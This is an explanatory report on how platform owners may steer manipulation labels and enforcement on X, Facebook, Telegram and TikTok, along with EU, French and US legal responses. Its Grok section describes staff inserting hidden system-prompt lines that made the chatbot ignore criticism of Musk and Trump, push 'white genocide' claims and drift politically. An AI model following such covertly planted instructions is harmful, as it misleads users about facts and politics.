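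The hidden limits were real, and in this case staff knew that the cited rule fitted poorly. Twitter had said publicly in 2018 that it did not "shadow ban" anyone, but it defined the term narrowly, as hiding posts from everyone except their author. The documents don't establish that the limits fell mainly on conservatives. Nobody published the complete lists, and Musk had chosen who saw the files. Twitter's own researchers found in 2021 that its ranking amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries they studied. Instructions in Raichik's file also barred staff from acting against the account without consulting senior colleagues, a protection that ordinary users lacked.

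### The sale of the "verified" badge

A verification badge is roughly the opposite of a manipulation label, because the platform uses it to vouch for an account. Twitter introduced its blue tick in 2009 to stop people from impersonating celebrities, and staff checked the identity of each account's owner. On 9 November 2022 the company began selling the tick for $7.99 a month. Impostors promptly bought ticks for accounts in the names of Donald Trump, LeBron James and the drug company Eli Lilly, among others. Twitter paused sales two days later and resumed them in December under somewhat stricter conditions.

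In December 2025, the European Commission found in its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) that the design of X's verification badge deceived users. X had kept nearly the same badge and the words "This account is verified" while removing most of the checks behind them. From figures that X supplied, the Commission calculated that reviewers spent at most 53 to 79 seconds on each application. It also relied on a survey in which more than half of respondents wrongly believed that Twitter still required proof of identity.

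The evidence of what the company knew is unusually good. Before the launch, Twitter employees wrote a document warning that the feature would confuse users and invite impersonation, especially around elections. A former employee confirmed to the Commission that the decision-makers had received it. In papers supporting its risk assessment, X conceded that some users might wrongly think it had verified subscribers' identities and let those accounts unduly influence their civic beliefs. It told the Commission that it had never tested how users understood the tick.

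X made ten counter-arguments, all of which the Commission rejected. It said the law was unclear, the Commission had issued no guidance, and heavy press coverage had taught the average user what the tick now meant. It criticised the survey, which three students and their supervisor had run on a small American sample. It pointed out that the old system had also caused confusion, and that Twitter had paused it in 2017. It also objected that using its own risk assessment against it would encourage platforms to write less in future ones.

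The finding is the most formal in the record, but it concerns deception rather than favouritism, since X sold the tick to everybody on the same terms. It is still relevant to manipulation. The former employee told the Commission that an $8 charge may deter some spammers but is trivial for a government running an influence operation. X also ranks paying subscribers' replies higher, so such an operation gets extra reach along with the badge. In *The Digital Service's Act Main Character*, a commentary on the decision, Peers (2025) notes that the €120 million fine covered three breaches, and that the Commission had not yet reached even a preliminary finding on how well X's rules deal with disinformation.

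### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok is a public example of someone editing the instructions of a model under the same owner, though it isn't a manipulation classifier. In February 2025 users noticed a new line in its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. The line told Grok to ignore all sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone, and that xAI had removed it as soon as people pointed it out. He also said that Musk was "not involved at any point" (Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

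If Babuschkin was right, an employee guessed what would help and had the access to act on the guess, without anyone giving an order. That is still worrying, because it means an owner's interests can shape a system without the owner doing anything.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change by someone who had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports.

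The July changes look more deliberate. xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and users reported a shift to the right. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) says in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that it was unclear whether Musk was behind the change. Another episode links him more closely to an edit. After Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok then named low fertility rates, a long-standing concern of his (Here & Now, *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself*, 2025).

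To measure the drift, the New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under each successive system prompt (The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By 11 July the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, but to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025)). Editing a prompt is evidently a quick but imprecise way to change a model's politics. A manipulation classifier would be easier to slant, because an owner would need to change its answers about only a few accounts.

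Users caught the February change because xAI let them read the prompt. Nobody outside X can read the instructions or code behind its manipulation labels in the same way.

### Cases that do concern manipulation

The strongest cases about manipulation labels come from companies that Musk didn't own. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist who worked on fake engagement at Facebook, described several in an internal farewell memo when the company dismissed her in September 2020. BuzzFeed News reported on the leaked memo that month, and Zhang went public in The Guardian in April 2021. In Honduras, the administrators of President Juan Orlando Hernández's page ran hundreds of other pages that were made to look like ordinary people and liked his posts. Zhang reported this in August 2018. Facebook removed the network nearly a year later, in July 2019, and said the people behind it included social media managers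 for the Honduran government. In Azerbaijan, she said, Facebook took more than a year to act against a network that harassed the opposition. In India, by her account, staff were ready to remove a network until they learned that a member of parliament from the governing party seemed to be directly involved, after which her requests went unanswered.

Facebook said it fundamentally disagreed with Zhang's description of its priorities, and that it had taken down more than 100 coordinated networks, about half of them domestic. The Honduran delay is well supported, because Facebook later confirmed that the network was real. The motive for the delay is less certain. Zhang mostly described a company that cared more about spam, the United States and its press coverage than about smaller countries. Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes throughout, but her account doesn't depend on any order from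 him.

Facebook also had an allowlist. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal documents on a programme called XCheck, which gave at least 5.8 million prominent users special handling in 2020 and spared some of them the usual penalties. Facebook said it had designed the system to add a second check in difficult cases and was working to improve it.

Twitter allowlisted accounts connected to the US military. In July 2017 an official working with US Central Command asked Twitter for special treatment for 52 Arabic-language accounts. Lee Fang reported in The Intercept in December 2022, based on internal emails, that Twitter gave them a tag that protected them from spam and abuse flags. Some of the accounts later hid their military connection. Executives knew by 2020 that the Pentagon ran covert accounts, but they left many up, some for two years or more, while publicly promising to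 remove state-backed networks. A Twitter official told Fang that they felt deceived when the accounts went from open to covert. DiResta writes that the Stanford group eventually examined covert operations by Pentagon-linked contractors, after the platforms had acted. The emails show that Twitter enforced a manipulation rule selectively while its ownership was dispersed.

The comparable evidence about X under Musk is thinner. According to The Washington Post, X had largely withdrawn by early 2024 from the arrangements through which platforms share information about influence networks. DiResta reports that the Stanford group found dozens of accounts that Meta had already identified still active on X, including 81 linked to China. Anyone could have checked that those accounts were live, so the observation is solid, but why they stayed up is open to argument. Tesla's large factory in Shanghai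 gives Musk an interest in good relations with Beijing. However, X had also cut its safety staff heavily, and a team that no longer receives other companies' leads will miss networks from every country. X's announcement in August 2026 that it had found a Chinese network is also evidence against a standing order to protect Chinese networks.

### Telegram, TikTok and Community Notes

Telegram's clearest case came during Russia's parliamentary election in September 2021, when its owner, Pavel Durov, announced that it would suspend election campaign bots to respect the country's ban on campaigning during the vote. That night, Telegram users lost access to the bot of Alexei Navalny's movement, which recommended the candidates most likely to beat the governing party. The rule was formally neutral, but the opposition depended on such a bot far more than the governing party did.

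In April 2024 Telegram blocked several official Ukrainian bots, including one that military intelligence used to collect reports about Russian forces. Telegram soon restored them and called the block a false positive. That explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it.

Within days of TikTok's US business changing control in January 2026, users complained that videos critical of immigration raids wouldn't upload or got no views. The company blamed a power failure at a US data centre, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California announced a review. The timing was suspicious, but a data-centre failure would also produce videos with no views, so deliberate suppression remains an inference from outcomes.

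Musk has also complained about Community Notes, which lets X's users write corrections to posts and displays those rated helpful by people who usually disagree. In February 2025, during an argument over President Zelensky's approval ratings in Ukraine, he wrote that governments and legacy media were increasingly gaming the system and that he was working to fix it. His statement shows that he intended to change the system but doesn't prove that X did. It is the closest he has come in public to treating an unwelcome result as manipulation. X publishes the code and the ratings behind the notes, so outsiders could fairly easily find a crude change to the scoring.

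### What sole control adds

The cases look less one-sided when they are sorted by who controlled the company.

| Case | Control at the time | Manipulation label? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loder, 2022 | Musk | No, ban evasion | Documented order |
| Journalists, 2022 | Musk | No, privacy | Musk's reversal documented, his order inferred |
| Boost to Musk's posts, 2023 | Musk | No, ranking | Documented by leaks, partly measured, denied |
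| Delayed links, 2023 | Musk | No | Measured, source of the order unknown |
| Klippenstein, 2024 | Musk | No, privacy | Block documented, favouritism inferred |
| Accounts left up, by 2024 | Musk | Yes | Measured, motive unknown |
| "Verified" badge, from 2022 | Musk | A claim of authenticity | Documented deception, no favouritism |
| Grok's instructions, 2025 | Musk | No | Edits documented, drift measured |
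| Honduras network, 2018–19 | Zuckerberg | Yes | Delay documented, motive disputed |
| Ukrainian bots, 2024 | Durov | Probably | Block documented, bias inferred |
| Pentagon accounts, from 2017 | Dispersed | Yes | Documented |
| Laptop story, 2020 | Dispersed | Partly, a suspected hack | Documented, error admitted |
| Hidden limits, 2018–22 | Dispersed | No | Limits documented, bias inferred |

Uneven enforcement doesn't require a single owner. When Weiss called for the journalists' reinstatement in December 2022, she said that the new management seemed to have the same problem with whims and biases as the old. The table can't show whether single ownership produces more of it, because journalists watch X far more closely than they watch most companies, and because Musk released his predecessors' files but not his own.

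Sole control ought to make interference faster, and the record partly supports this. In February 2023, Twitter's engineers rebuilt the ranking of Musk's posts in less than a day. The company also wrote a new privacy rule and suspended journalists under it within two days. But Twitter blocked the Hunter Biden laptop story on the day it appeared, when the company had no controlling owner. Although any platform can punish quickly, the ranking change was unusual because dozens of engineers dropped their other work to build something for one user.

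The evidence on internal vetoes is stronger. Platformer reported that Musk had dismissed an engineer who told him that his view counts were falling partly because interest in him had declined. The written warning about the verified badge didn't stop its launch. The committees at the old Twitter didn't stop the hidden limits or the special treatment of the Pentagon's accounts either, but they did write down their doubts, which is how the public learned that staff thought the case against Libs of TikTok was weak. The only known record in the Loder case is one line that gives no reason.

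In these cases, leaks came sooner under Musk than under dispersed ownership, contrary to the expected pattern. Bloomberg obtained the Loder message within about two months and Platformer described the boost within two days, while the allowlist for the Pentagon's accounts stayed secret for five years. But the leaks about Musk's orders cluster in the first months after the purchase, when many employees from the old company were still there or had just left. Since then, most of the evidence has come from outside, through link tests, published prompts and users' complaints. Either Musk has intervened less or fewer people are willing to talk about it, and his threats to sue leakers make it hard to tell which.

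None of the Musk-era cases involves an order to apply or withhold a manipulation label. Loder's suspension comes closest, because ban evasion is also an accusation of hiding who runs an account. Only a leak connected that suspension to Musk.

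## Who is legally answerable for the system

A regulator can hold an owner responsible even without a leaked order, by proving that the owner controls the company. Control leaves more records than interference does, including share registers, articles of association, court files and the owner's announcements.

An Irish subsidiary, X Internet Unlimited Company, runs X's European service. Its staff may have no control over the detection system's thresholds or allowlists, so a penalty against it alone might not affect the people who do. On 5 December 2025, the European Commission therefore addressed its decision to four parties: the Irish company, two American holding companies called X Holdings Corp. and X.AI Holdings Corp., and Elon Musk personally. The Commission calls the four together "the provider of X".

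The Commission marked the text as sensitive and restricted it to people who needed to know. The public can read it because the US House Judiciary Committee posted it online. The committee had subpoenaed ten technology companies for their communications with foreign governments, and its staff attack the DSA as a censorship law in *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026). Redactions in the posted text hide Musk's exact stake.

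### How the Commission reached Musk

The DSA puts its duties on the "provider" of a service but doesn't define the word. The Commission started from the everyday meaning of any person, company or economic entity that provides a service. It argued that the law regulates an activity, whatever the legal form of those who carry it out. It also reasoned that if a subsidiary only carries out its parent's instructions, someone at the parent has to make the decisions needed for the service to comply with the law. And the DSA ties fines to the worldwide turnover of an "undertaking", a term from EU merger law that can cover a whole corporate group. The Commission concluded that a provider can be an *economic unit*, meaning several legal entities that act as one in the market, and that the unit can include a controlling shareholder.

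The test for belonging to the unit is *decisive influence*. A parent has it if the subsidiary follows the parent's instructions in all material respects instead of deciding its own conduct. Under EU competition law, courts presume that a parent with 100% of the shares exercises this influence unless the parent proves otherwise. X.AI Holdings owned all of X Holdings, which owned all of X Corp., which owned the Irish company through two more companies. The Commission could therefore trace control from the Irish company to X.AI Holdings without using internal emails as evidence.

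Musk owned most but not all of the shares, so the Commission gathered more evidence of his control. In June 2024 it had asked the Irish company about its corporate structure, and the company answered two days later that "Elon Musk ultimately controls X Holdings Corp." The Commission also cited the holding company's articles of association, Twitter's last filing with US regulators, and a California court order that described Musk as chairman, sole director and controlling shareholder.

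It then turned to Musk's own posts. In November 2022 he announced the $8 badge and later its return. In February 2023 he defended the end of free access to Twitter's API, saying "bot scammers & opinion manipulators" were abusing it. In March 2025 he announced that xAI had bought X. These posts matter because EU law distinguishes owning a company from running it. In *Cassa di Risparmio di Firenze* (2006), the Court of Justice held that merely holding a controlling stake isn't an economic activity, but taking part in the company's management is.

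The posts are also the easiest part of the argument for X to attack. The DSA began to apply to X on 28 August 2023, and every listed post except the one about the merger is older. X also told the Commission in May 2025 that the Irish company would "exercise exclusive decision-making authority" over the service in the EU. The Commission recorded this assurance and held Musk responsible anyway. A court might want newer evidence of his involvement, although his power over the company that gave the assurance hadn't changed.

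The same steps work for other platforms. An investigator can start with the company named in the terms of service and trace its ownership upwards. Wherever one company owns all of the next, the presumption applies. Otherwise, the investigator needs evidence of voting power, the right to appoint directors, and product decisions that the owner took personally. At Meta, these steps lead to Mark Zuckerberg, who announced in a January 2025 video that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. The video is the same kind of evidence as Musk's posts, but whether it would make Zuckerberg personally part of a provider is untested.

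### X's objections

X argued that the Commission was contradicting itself. In April 2023 the Commission had designated X as a very large online platform in a decision addressed only to the Irish company, and under the EU treaties a decision binds only those it addresses. The Commission answered that it had designated a service, not a company. Before designation it could ask only for user numbers, so it could not find out who controlled the Irish company. It had also sent copies of the decision to X Holdings and X Corp. X also argued that the DSA deliberately says "provider" and not "undertaking", and the Commission replied that "undertaking" is a competition-law term. That reply is a little awkward, because the Commission also took its test of decisive influence from competition law.

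X also said that only the entity that hosts the service can meet the duties of a host. In July 2024 the Commission had extended its investigation to a "Musk Group" that included SpaceX, the tunnelling firm The Boring Company and the brain-implant firm Neuralink. X objected that these businesses had nothing to do with social media. The Commission replied that the law would be ineffective unless it reached whoever makes the ultimate strategic decisions about the interface. But the final decision names only Musk and companies in X's chain of ownership, so X's objection to including unrelated businesses no longer applied.

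X's remaining objection relied on *Sumal* (2021), in which a Spanish firm sought damages from a Mercedes-Benz subsidiary for its parent's part in a cartel. The Court of Justice required a specific link between the subsidiary's business and the infringement, and X said the Commission had shown no such link. The Commission answered that *Sumal* protects a subsidiary from paying for something its parent did in an unrelated business. Here the Commission was holding the parent responsible for a service the subsidiary ran, and it said this requires no such link. That distinction makes sense for a parent that directs its subsidiary, but extending it to an individual under the DSA is new, and no EU court has yet ruled on it.

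The Commission holds the four parties jointly and severally liable because they form one unit. It can demand the whole fine from any of them, so Musk couldn't avoid paying by leaving the Irish company without money.

### What the fine covers

The fine of €120 million (about $140 million) was for X's misleading verified badge, its inadequate public archive of advertisements, and its obstruction of researchers who asked for data. No part of it concerns a decision about whether to label a suspected influence operation.

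The Commission didn't count revenue from Musk's space and infrastructure businesses when it set X's fine, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025). A future fine could be much larger, because SpaceX has since become X's parent. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) puts the combined business's 2025 revenue at $18.67 billion. If the Commission treated SpaceX as part of the provider, the 6% ceiling on that revenue would be about $1.1 billion, or eight times the fine it imposed. The December decision doesn't name SpaceX, but the Commission's reasoning about parent companies seems to cover it.

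In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the violations, BSS reports in *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). The plan covers the advertising archive and researchers' access to data, and the dispute over the fine continues separately, according to the case timeline in *X v. The European Commission* by Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF), a conservative American legal group that supports X in the case.

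### The challenge in the EU's General Court

Musk, X and X.AI Holdings each appealed the EU's €120 million fine on 16 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. The Record's *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU's record €120 million fine* reports four court listings. ADF International (2026) says X accuses the Commission of prosecutorial bias and of violating its right to due process. Members of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a researchers' association, have asked to join the case on the Commission's side because X's conduct kept them from using public data.

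The US Justice Department announced on 24 September that it had applied to support X against the European Commission. An assistant attorney general said the Commission had tried to extend its authority to American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". The Commission's spokesperson answered that the EU had a sovereign right to legislate and had a lot of evidence. The application was the department's second intervention for a Musk company in three months, after one in a lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines (Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

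If the court accepted the department's argument, the Commission could still fine X's Irish subsidiary but could no longer act directly against Musk and the holding companies, who give the subsidiary its instructions. The case was still pending in late September.

### The open case on manipulation

The Commission has a separate case that comes closer to manipulation labels. The proceedings it opened against X in December 2023 also cover the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, which extend to harm from fake or automated accounts. The Commission said it would look at how well X countered information manipulation, notably with Community Notes. It did not rule on these duties in its December 2025 decision, and this part of the investigation remains open. Lorcan Price, a lawyer who criticised the DSA in a statement to the House committee, cites a January 2026 Commission announcement of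 a further investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems.

Even a finding against X might not settle whether it labels accounts evenly, because a platform can do too little about manipulation without favouring anybody. Article 14(4) of the DSA addresses favouritism more directly. It requires platforms of every size to enforce their own rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with regard for users' fundamental rights. A company that removed its owner's critics but spared the owner's supporters for the same conduct would have trouble calling that objective. But Article 14 isn't among the provisions the Commission listed when it opened the X case.

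A wrongly labelled user can't count on suing under the DSA either. Peers notes that the EU's courts haven't yet clarified whether individuals can enforce it against a platform. For very large platforms, that leaves enforcement to the Commission, which has been looking at manipulation on X for three years.

### The criminal investigation in France

French prosecutors are pursuing Musk personally by a different route. In July 2025 they opened an investigation into suspected abuse of X's algorithm and fraudulent extraction of data. One suspected offence is tampering with an automated data system, which prosecutors more often use against hackers than over a company's own system. Musk called the investigation "politically motivated".

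On 3 February 2026 French police, with Europol, searched X's Paris office. By then the investigation also covered far-right content that X had allegedly boosted and sexualised deepfakes made by Grok (Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026), relayed from Deutsche Welle). Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May the prosecutor's office announced that investigating judges were taking over, and asked them to place Musk, former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. If the suspects ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant that would have the same effect as placing them under formal investigation (Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026)).

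Formal investigation is a stage of French procedure in which judges treat someone as a suspect, not a conviction. In late August, Johanna Brousse, the prosecutor who heads the Paris cybercrime section, was still calling for it in a book described in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026), which suggests the judges hadn't yet taken that step. The case concerns ranking, data and Grok more than manipulation labels, but the judges can seize documents and might find out who ordered a change to X's algorithm, which nobody outside the company has managed to do.

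### Why American law protects the owner

In the United States, the owner has a free-speech defence under the First Amendment. Texas had forbidden large platforms to remove or demote posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida had restricted how they moderated political candidates and news organisations. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws might apply to. Five justices also said that a platform expresses itself when it chooses which posts to include in a feed and in what order, and that a state may not interfere merely to achieve a better balance of views. The other four did not join that part of the opinion because they thought it was too early to decide.

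A state law that required X to treat all suspected networks alike, whatever their politics, would therefore be hard to defend under *Moody*. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, questioned whether a platform is still expressing a human choice when it leaves an AI to decide what counts as hateful. She also suggested that First Amendment protection might differ if foreign executives abroad made the policy. An owner who writes a rule and has a model apply it is fairly well protected under *Moody*, more so than one who can't explain what the model is doing.

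Shareholders have little legal recourse either. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that disputes over how it is run must go to the Texas Business Court, with no jury and no class actions. The law presumes that directors acted in good faith, and to overcome that, a shareholder has to prove something like fraud or intentional misconduct.

### The owner's case

An owner can also defend this position on principle. A newspaper proprietor decides which letters to print and doesn't owe the other side an equal number. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked. If officials could order a platform to be even-handed, they would decide what counts as even-handed, and some governments run influence operations themselves, as the Pentagon did with covert accounts on Twitter.

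Having one owner also makes it easier to tell who is responsible. When Twitter had thousands of shareholders, outsiders couldn't tell which executive was responsible for leaving the Pentagon's accounts up. The Commission needed only a few pages to explain why Musk was responsible for X. Users who dislike his decisions can also move to Threads, Bluesky or Mastodon.

Editorial freedom is the strongest of these arguments, and a good reason to be wary of laws that dictate what a feed contains. Knowing whom to blame is useful only if that person has to answer. Musk didn't respond to the Commission's preliminary findings or ask to see its evidence, and the lawyers who replied for X had no authority to act for him. He has since gone to court, so he may yet have to explain his role. The freedom to leave helps people who know what the platform has done, but not users who never learn that X left a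 network alone, or voters who aren't on X but read news stories about what spread there.

### When the label is a statement of fact

Editorial freedom also doesn't protect false factual claims about accounts. Suppose the platform announced that the forty accounts campaigning against its owner's factory were a Chinese network. "We don't want these accounts here" would be an opinion, but "this network is Chinese" is a factual claim that login records would help to check. Similarly, a newspaper's freedom to leave out a letter doesn't entitle it to tell readers falsely that the writer is a foreign agent.

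In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court ruled that phrasing a statement as an opinion doesn't exempt it from defamation law if it implies facts that someone could prove false. Section 230, the law that shields platforms from most lawsuits over what users post, doesn't cover statements the platform writes itself. So one of the residents could sue, but he would have to show that the announcement identified him, that it was false, and that the company was at least careless. If he were a public figure, he would have to show that the company knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

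An owner could easily avoid most of this risk. The platform could say that the accounts "showed signs of coordination", which is much harder to prove false. It could announce a takedown without naming any accounts, or suspend the residents without announcing anything, which would leave no public statement to sue over.

Defamation law doesn't help when the platform withholds a label. If a contractor used forty phones to post praise for the factory and the owner told staff not to label the posts, the platform wouldn't have said anything false about anyone. American courts have also been unsympathetic to claims that a platform broke a public promise to enforce its rules neutrally. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a federal appeals court treated YouTube's statements about its neutrality as too vague to be false advertising.

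The EU's Article 14(4) could apply to both kinds of favouritism, because it governs how a platform enforces its rules, whether or not the platform announces anything. To use it against the factory owner, a regulator would have to show that the platform treated the residents and the contractor's phones differently even though they behaved alike.

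## Checking what the platform publishes about its enforcement

Anyone who suspects uneven treatment can start with what the company has already published, which they can read without a court order or the company's cooperation. Platforms announce a few takedowns individually and cover the rest in transparency reports, mostly as totals. Outsiders have been able to check some of X's takedown announcements and some of the figures in its transparency reports.

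### The bot farm and the data centres

On 27 August 2026, X announced that its safety team had found "a bot farm of approximately 200,000 accounts" while investigating suspected Chinese influence operations. It said 200 of them had been posting about American AI and energy policy in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate". The posts claimed that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills and straining the grid. Some included AI-generated cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense. X published a few screenshots and added that it suspends accounts that break its authenticity policy.

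Musk has a large stake in the debate over data centres because xAI trains its models in its own. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* noted that his wealth depends on them and that X did not respond to a request for comment.

X left out most of what a reader would need to judge the announcement. It didn't name the accounts or their operators, explain why it thought they were Chinese, or give the number of posts, their dates or their audience. It didn't describe what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. News reports differed on whether X had removed the network. Axios found it unclear what X would do about the accounts, while TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reported that X had suspended those that broke the policy.

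Darren Linvill, who co-directs a centre for research on online disinformation at Clemson University, checked part of what X published. One of X's screenshots showed the obscure hashtag #capacityauction, which refers to auctions in which an American grid operator pays power stations in advance to be available. Linvill searched Clemson's archive of data from suspended X accounts for the hashtag and found 90 posts, all from January. He identified at least 59 of X's accounts, none of which had any engagement. Each had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Most of the posts were links, several of them to local news about an auction in which the price had hit its legal cap. *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* (Stan, 2026) reports that Linvill called the episode a "non-story".

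Linvill's check found 59 of the 200 accounts through one hashtag, and would have missed any account that never used it. He also said that no real people saw the posts, but a lack of likes or replies doesn't show that, and only X has complete view counts. Still, accounts that X suspended after two or three posts are unlikely to have built an audience, and X could easily have said so if the other 141 had drawn a much larger one.

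### What people made of the number

X's announcement had 3.2 million views by 1 September, far more than the posts it described could have had. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* quoted some of the reactions. Jared Moskowitz, a Democratic congressman from Florida, wrote that China and other adversaries were running psychological operations through American platforms, and that "it has been working". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, quoted this and commented "true". Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, wrote that negative sentiment about data centres had started with China. The Free Beacon used the announcement to cast doubt on a pollster who had called the opposition to data centres organic.

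The Daily Wire told its readers that bots were prompting states such as Maine to ban new data centres. The 200,000 figure also came up in the debate in Alabama, which was about to elect a governor and its entire legislature (Alabama Daily News, 2026).

X's statement called the debate legitimate and said only that the accounts could manipulate it. A University of Pennsylvania survey in early August found that 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points from a survey in February and March. Ninety posts that drew no reaction can't have produced that shift.

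Suspicion of China also predated X's announcement, which gave people who already held this view a large number to quote. *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that in June, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese influence on the issue, and leading House Republicans wrote to the White House and the FBI. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* described wealthy investors who believed that China was paying local activists, despite a lack of evidence.

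The sparse announcement also caused trouble for a bystander, the small news website Southern Maryland Chronicle. The fake accounts had shared one of its articles, and X's example identified the site. Its publisher, David Higgins II, had to tell the Free Beacon that he had no relationship with the accounts and had never requested or paid for the promotion.

### Two fuller disclosures

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) had probably described the same campaign nearly three months earlier. It covers a group of ChatGPT users who asked for comic strips about capacity auctions and posted them on X with the hashtag #capacityauction. At least two of X's sample images had already appeared in OpenAI's report (TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026)).

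The other useful comparison is Twitter's October 2022 release of data on six networks through the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium, a programme for vetted researchers. Twitter's earlier approach was more open. In September 2021 it shared data on eight takedowns with the Stanford Internet Observatory, and that December it published the data alongside Stanford's analysis (Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of Twitter Takedowns Linked to Venezuela, Mexico, Tanzania, and China* (2021)).

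| | Twitter, October 2022 | OpenAI, June 2026 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,955 in six networks | No number | About 200,000, with 200 on data centres |
| Posts | All 705,864 given to researchers | Screenshots | Screenshots |
| Who was behind them | Signs of a location in China or Iran | Probably staff of a private Chinese firm with provincial-level government clients | "Suspected Chinese" |
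| Grounds for that | Technical indicators | Language of the prompts, use of VPNs, an uploaded work report | None given |
| Engagement | Researchers could count it | No evidence of meaningful spread | None given |

OpenAI's and Twitter's disclosures were fuller but still incomplete. OpenAI didn't say how many accounts it had banned and published no dataset, so readers have to trust its description of the prompts. The researchers who studied Twitter's data never saw the technical indicators behind it. Both companies nevertheless gave readers much more to test than X did.

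### What to ask of an announcement

X suspends hundreds of millions of accounts for manipulation and publicly describes almost none of them. DiResta calls the August announcement its first public takedown in years, so readers have reason to ask why the company chose this network. In March, British MPs on the Foreign Affairs Committee questioned X about a network with far more reach. The chair, Emily Thornberry, described about 1,300 accounts that posed as Scottish nationalists but operated from Iran and had 224 million views in total. Wifredo Fernández, who leads X's government affairs team for the Americas, said that X had acted on "a number of accounts" and didn't have the figure to hand, according to the transcript on Beyond the Vote.

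Two cases are too few to show a pattern, and OpenAI's report had already made the data-centre accounts newsworthy. But a company can mislead by announcing only the networks that suit it, even if every announcement is true. The remedy is a list of all the networks it removed in the same period. Twitter's 2022 release covered only accounts that had discussed the midterms, but it included findings unwelcome to both parties. One China-linked network consisted mostly of fake Trump supporters who repeated claims of a stolen election, another supported gun control and a Democratic Senate candidate, and the Iran-linked accounts mostly posed as left-wing Americans.

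Readers should also ask when the posts appeared and when the platform acted. Linvill's posts date from January, and the accounts seem to have lasted only a few days, but X announced its findings in late August, when data centres had become a major issue in the midterm campaign. X may have needed that long to connect a few short-lived accounts to a much larger farm. It could settle the matter by publishing the dates of the first post, the detection, the suspension and the end of the investigation. It could also say whether it found the network itself or followed OpenAI's lead. Twitter told researchers that one of its 2022 investigations had begun with a tip from another company, and that government partners had flagged a different network.

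The data a platform releases about its enforcement matters more than the platform's description of it. *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* (DiResta, Cryst and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at Stanford and the Atlantic Council, came out six days after Twitter released data on six networks. The second-smallest network, with only five accounts, was one of the most interesting. It included a fake progressive group called 10Votes, whose most popular tweet had only 612 engagements. But the researchers found that a candidate for county commissioner in Texas had shared the group's endorsement on Facebook. They also found what was apparently the group's Reddit account, which seemed to help moderate a political forum. A screenshot selected by Twitter would have revealed none of this. Where a company won't release everything, it can let an outsider draw a random sample.

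A platform may know where a network operates without knowing who directs it. When a platform calls a network "Chinese", a reader should therefore ask whether the word refers to the accounts' location, the firm that ran them, the government that paid or the officials who chose the message. Twitter's evidence concerned location, which a skilled operator can fake, and for one network it pointed to both Iran and Israel. A website connected to another Iran-linked network had copied Western articles supporting the women's rights protests in Iran, which would be an odd choice for an Iranian government operation. The security firm Mandiant had only low confidence that this network served Iranian political interests.

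OpenAI said the operators of the data-centre campaign were "likely" part of a private company's social media team. For a second campaign, about tariffs and technology, it said it could not establish the operators' precise affiliation. X's phrase "suspected Chinese" is suitably cautious, but it could mean any of these things, and several commentators took it to mean the Chinese government.

The number of accounts in an operation is a poor guide to its reach. Most of the tweets in the 2022 release had no likes, but one Iran-linked network of sixteen accounts collected about 1.36 million likes. OpenAI uses the *Breakout Scale* to describe how far an operation has spread. Ben Nimmo, now its principal investigator for such cases, devised the scale. It runs from category one, for activity that stays within one community on one platform, to category six, for an operation that provokes a policy response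 or a call to violence. OpenAI put the tariff campaign in category one. It did not rate the data-centre campaign but reported no evidence of meaningful spread beyond the operation's own accounts. Nimmo told reporters that the debate over data centres already existed and that China was trying to interfere in it (Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026)).

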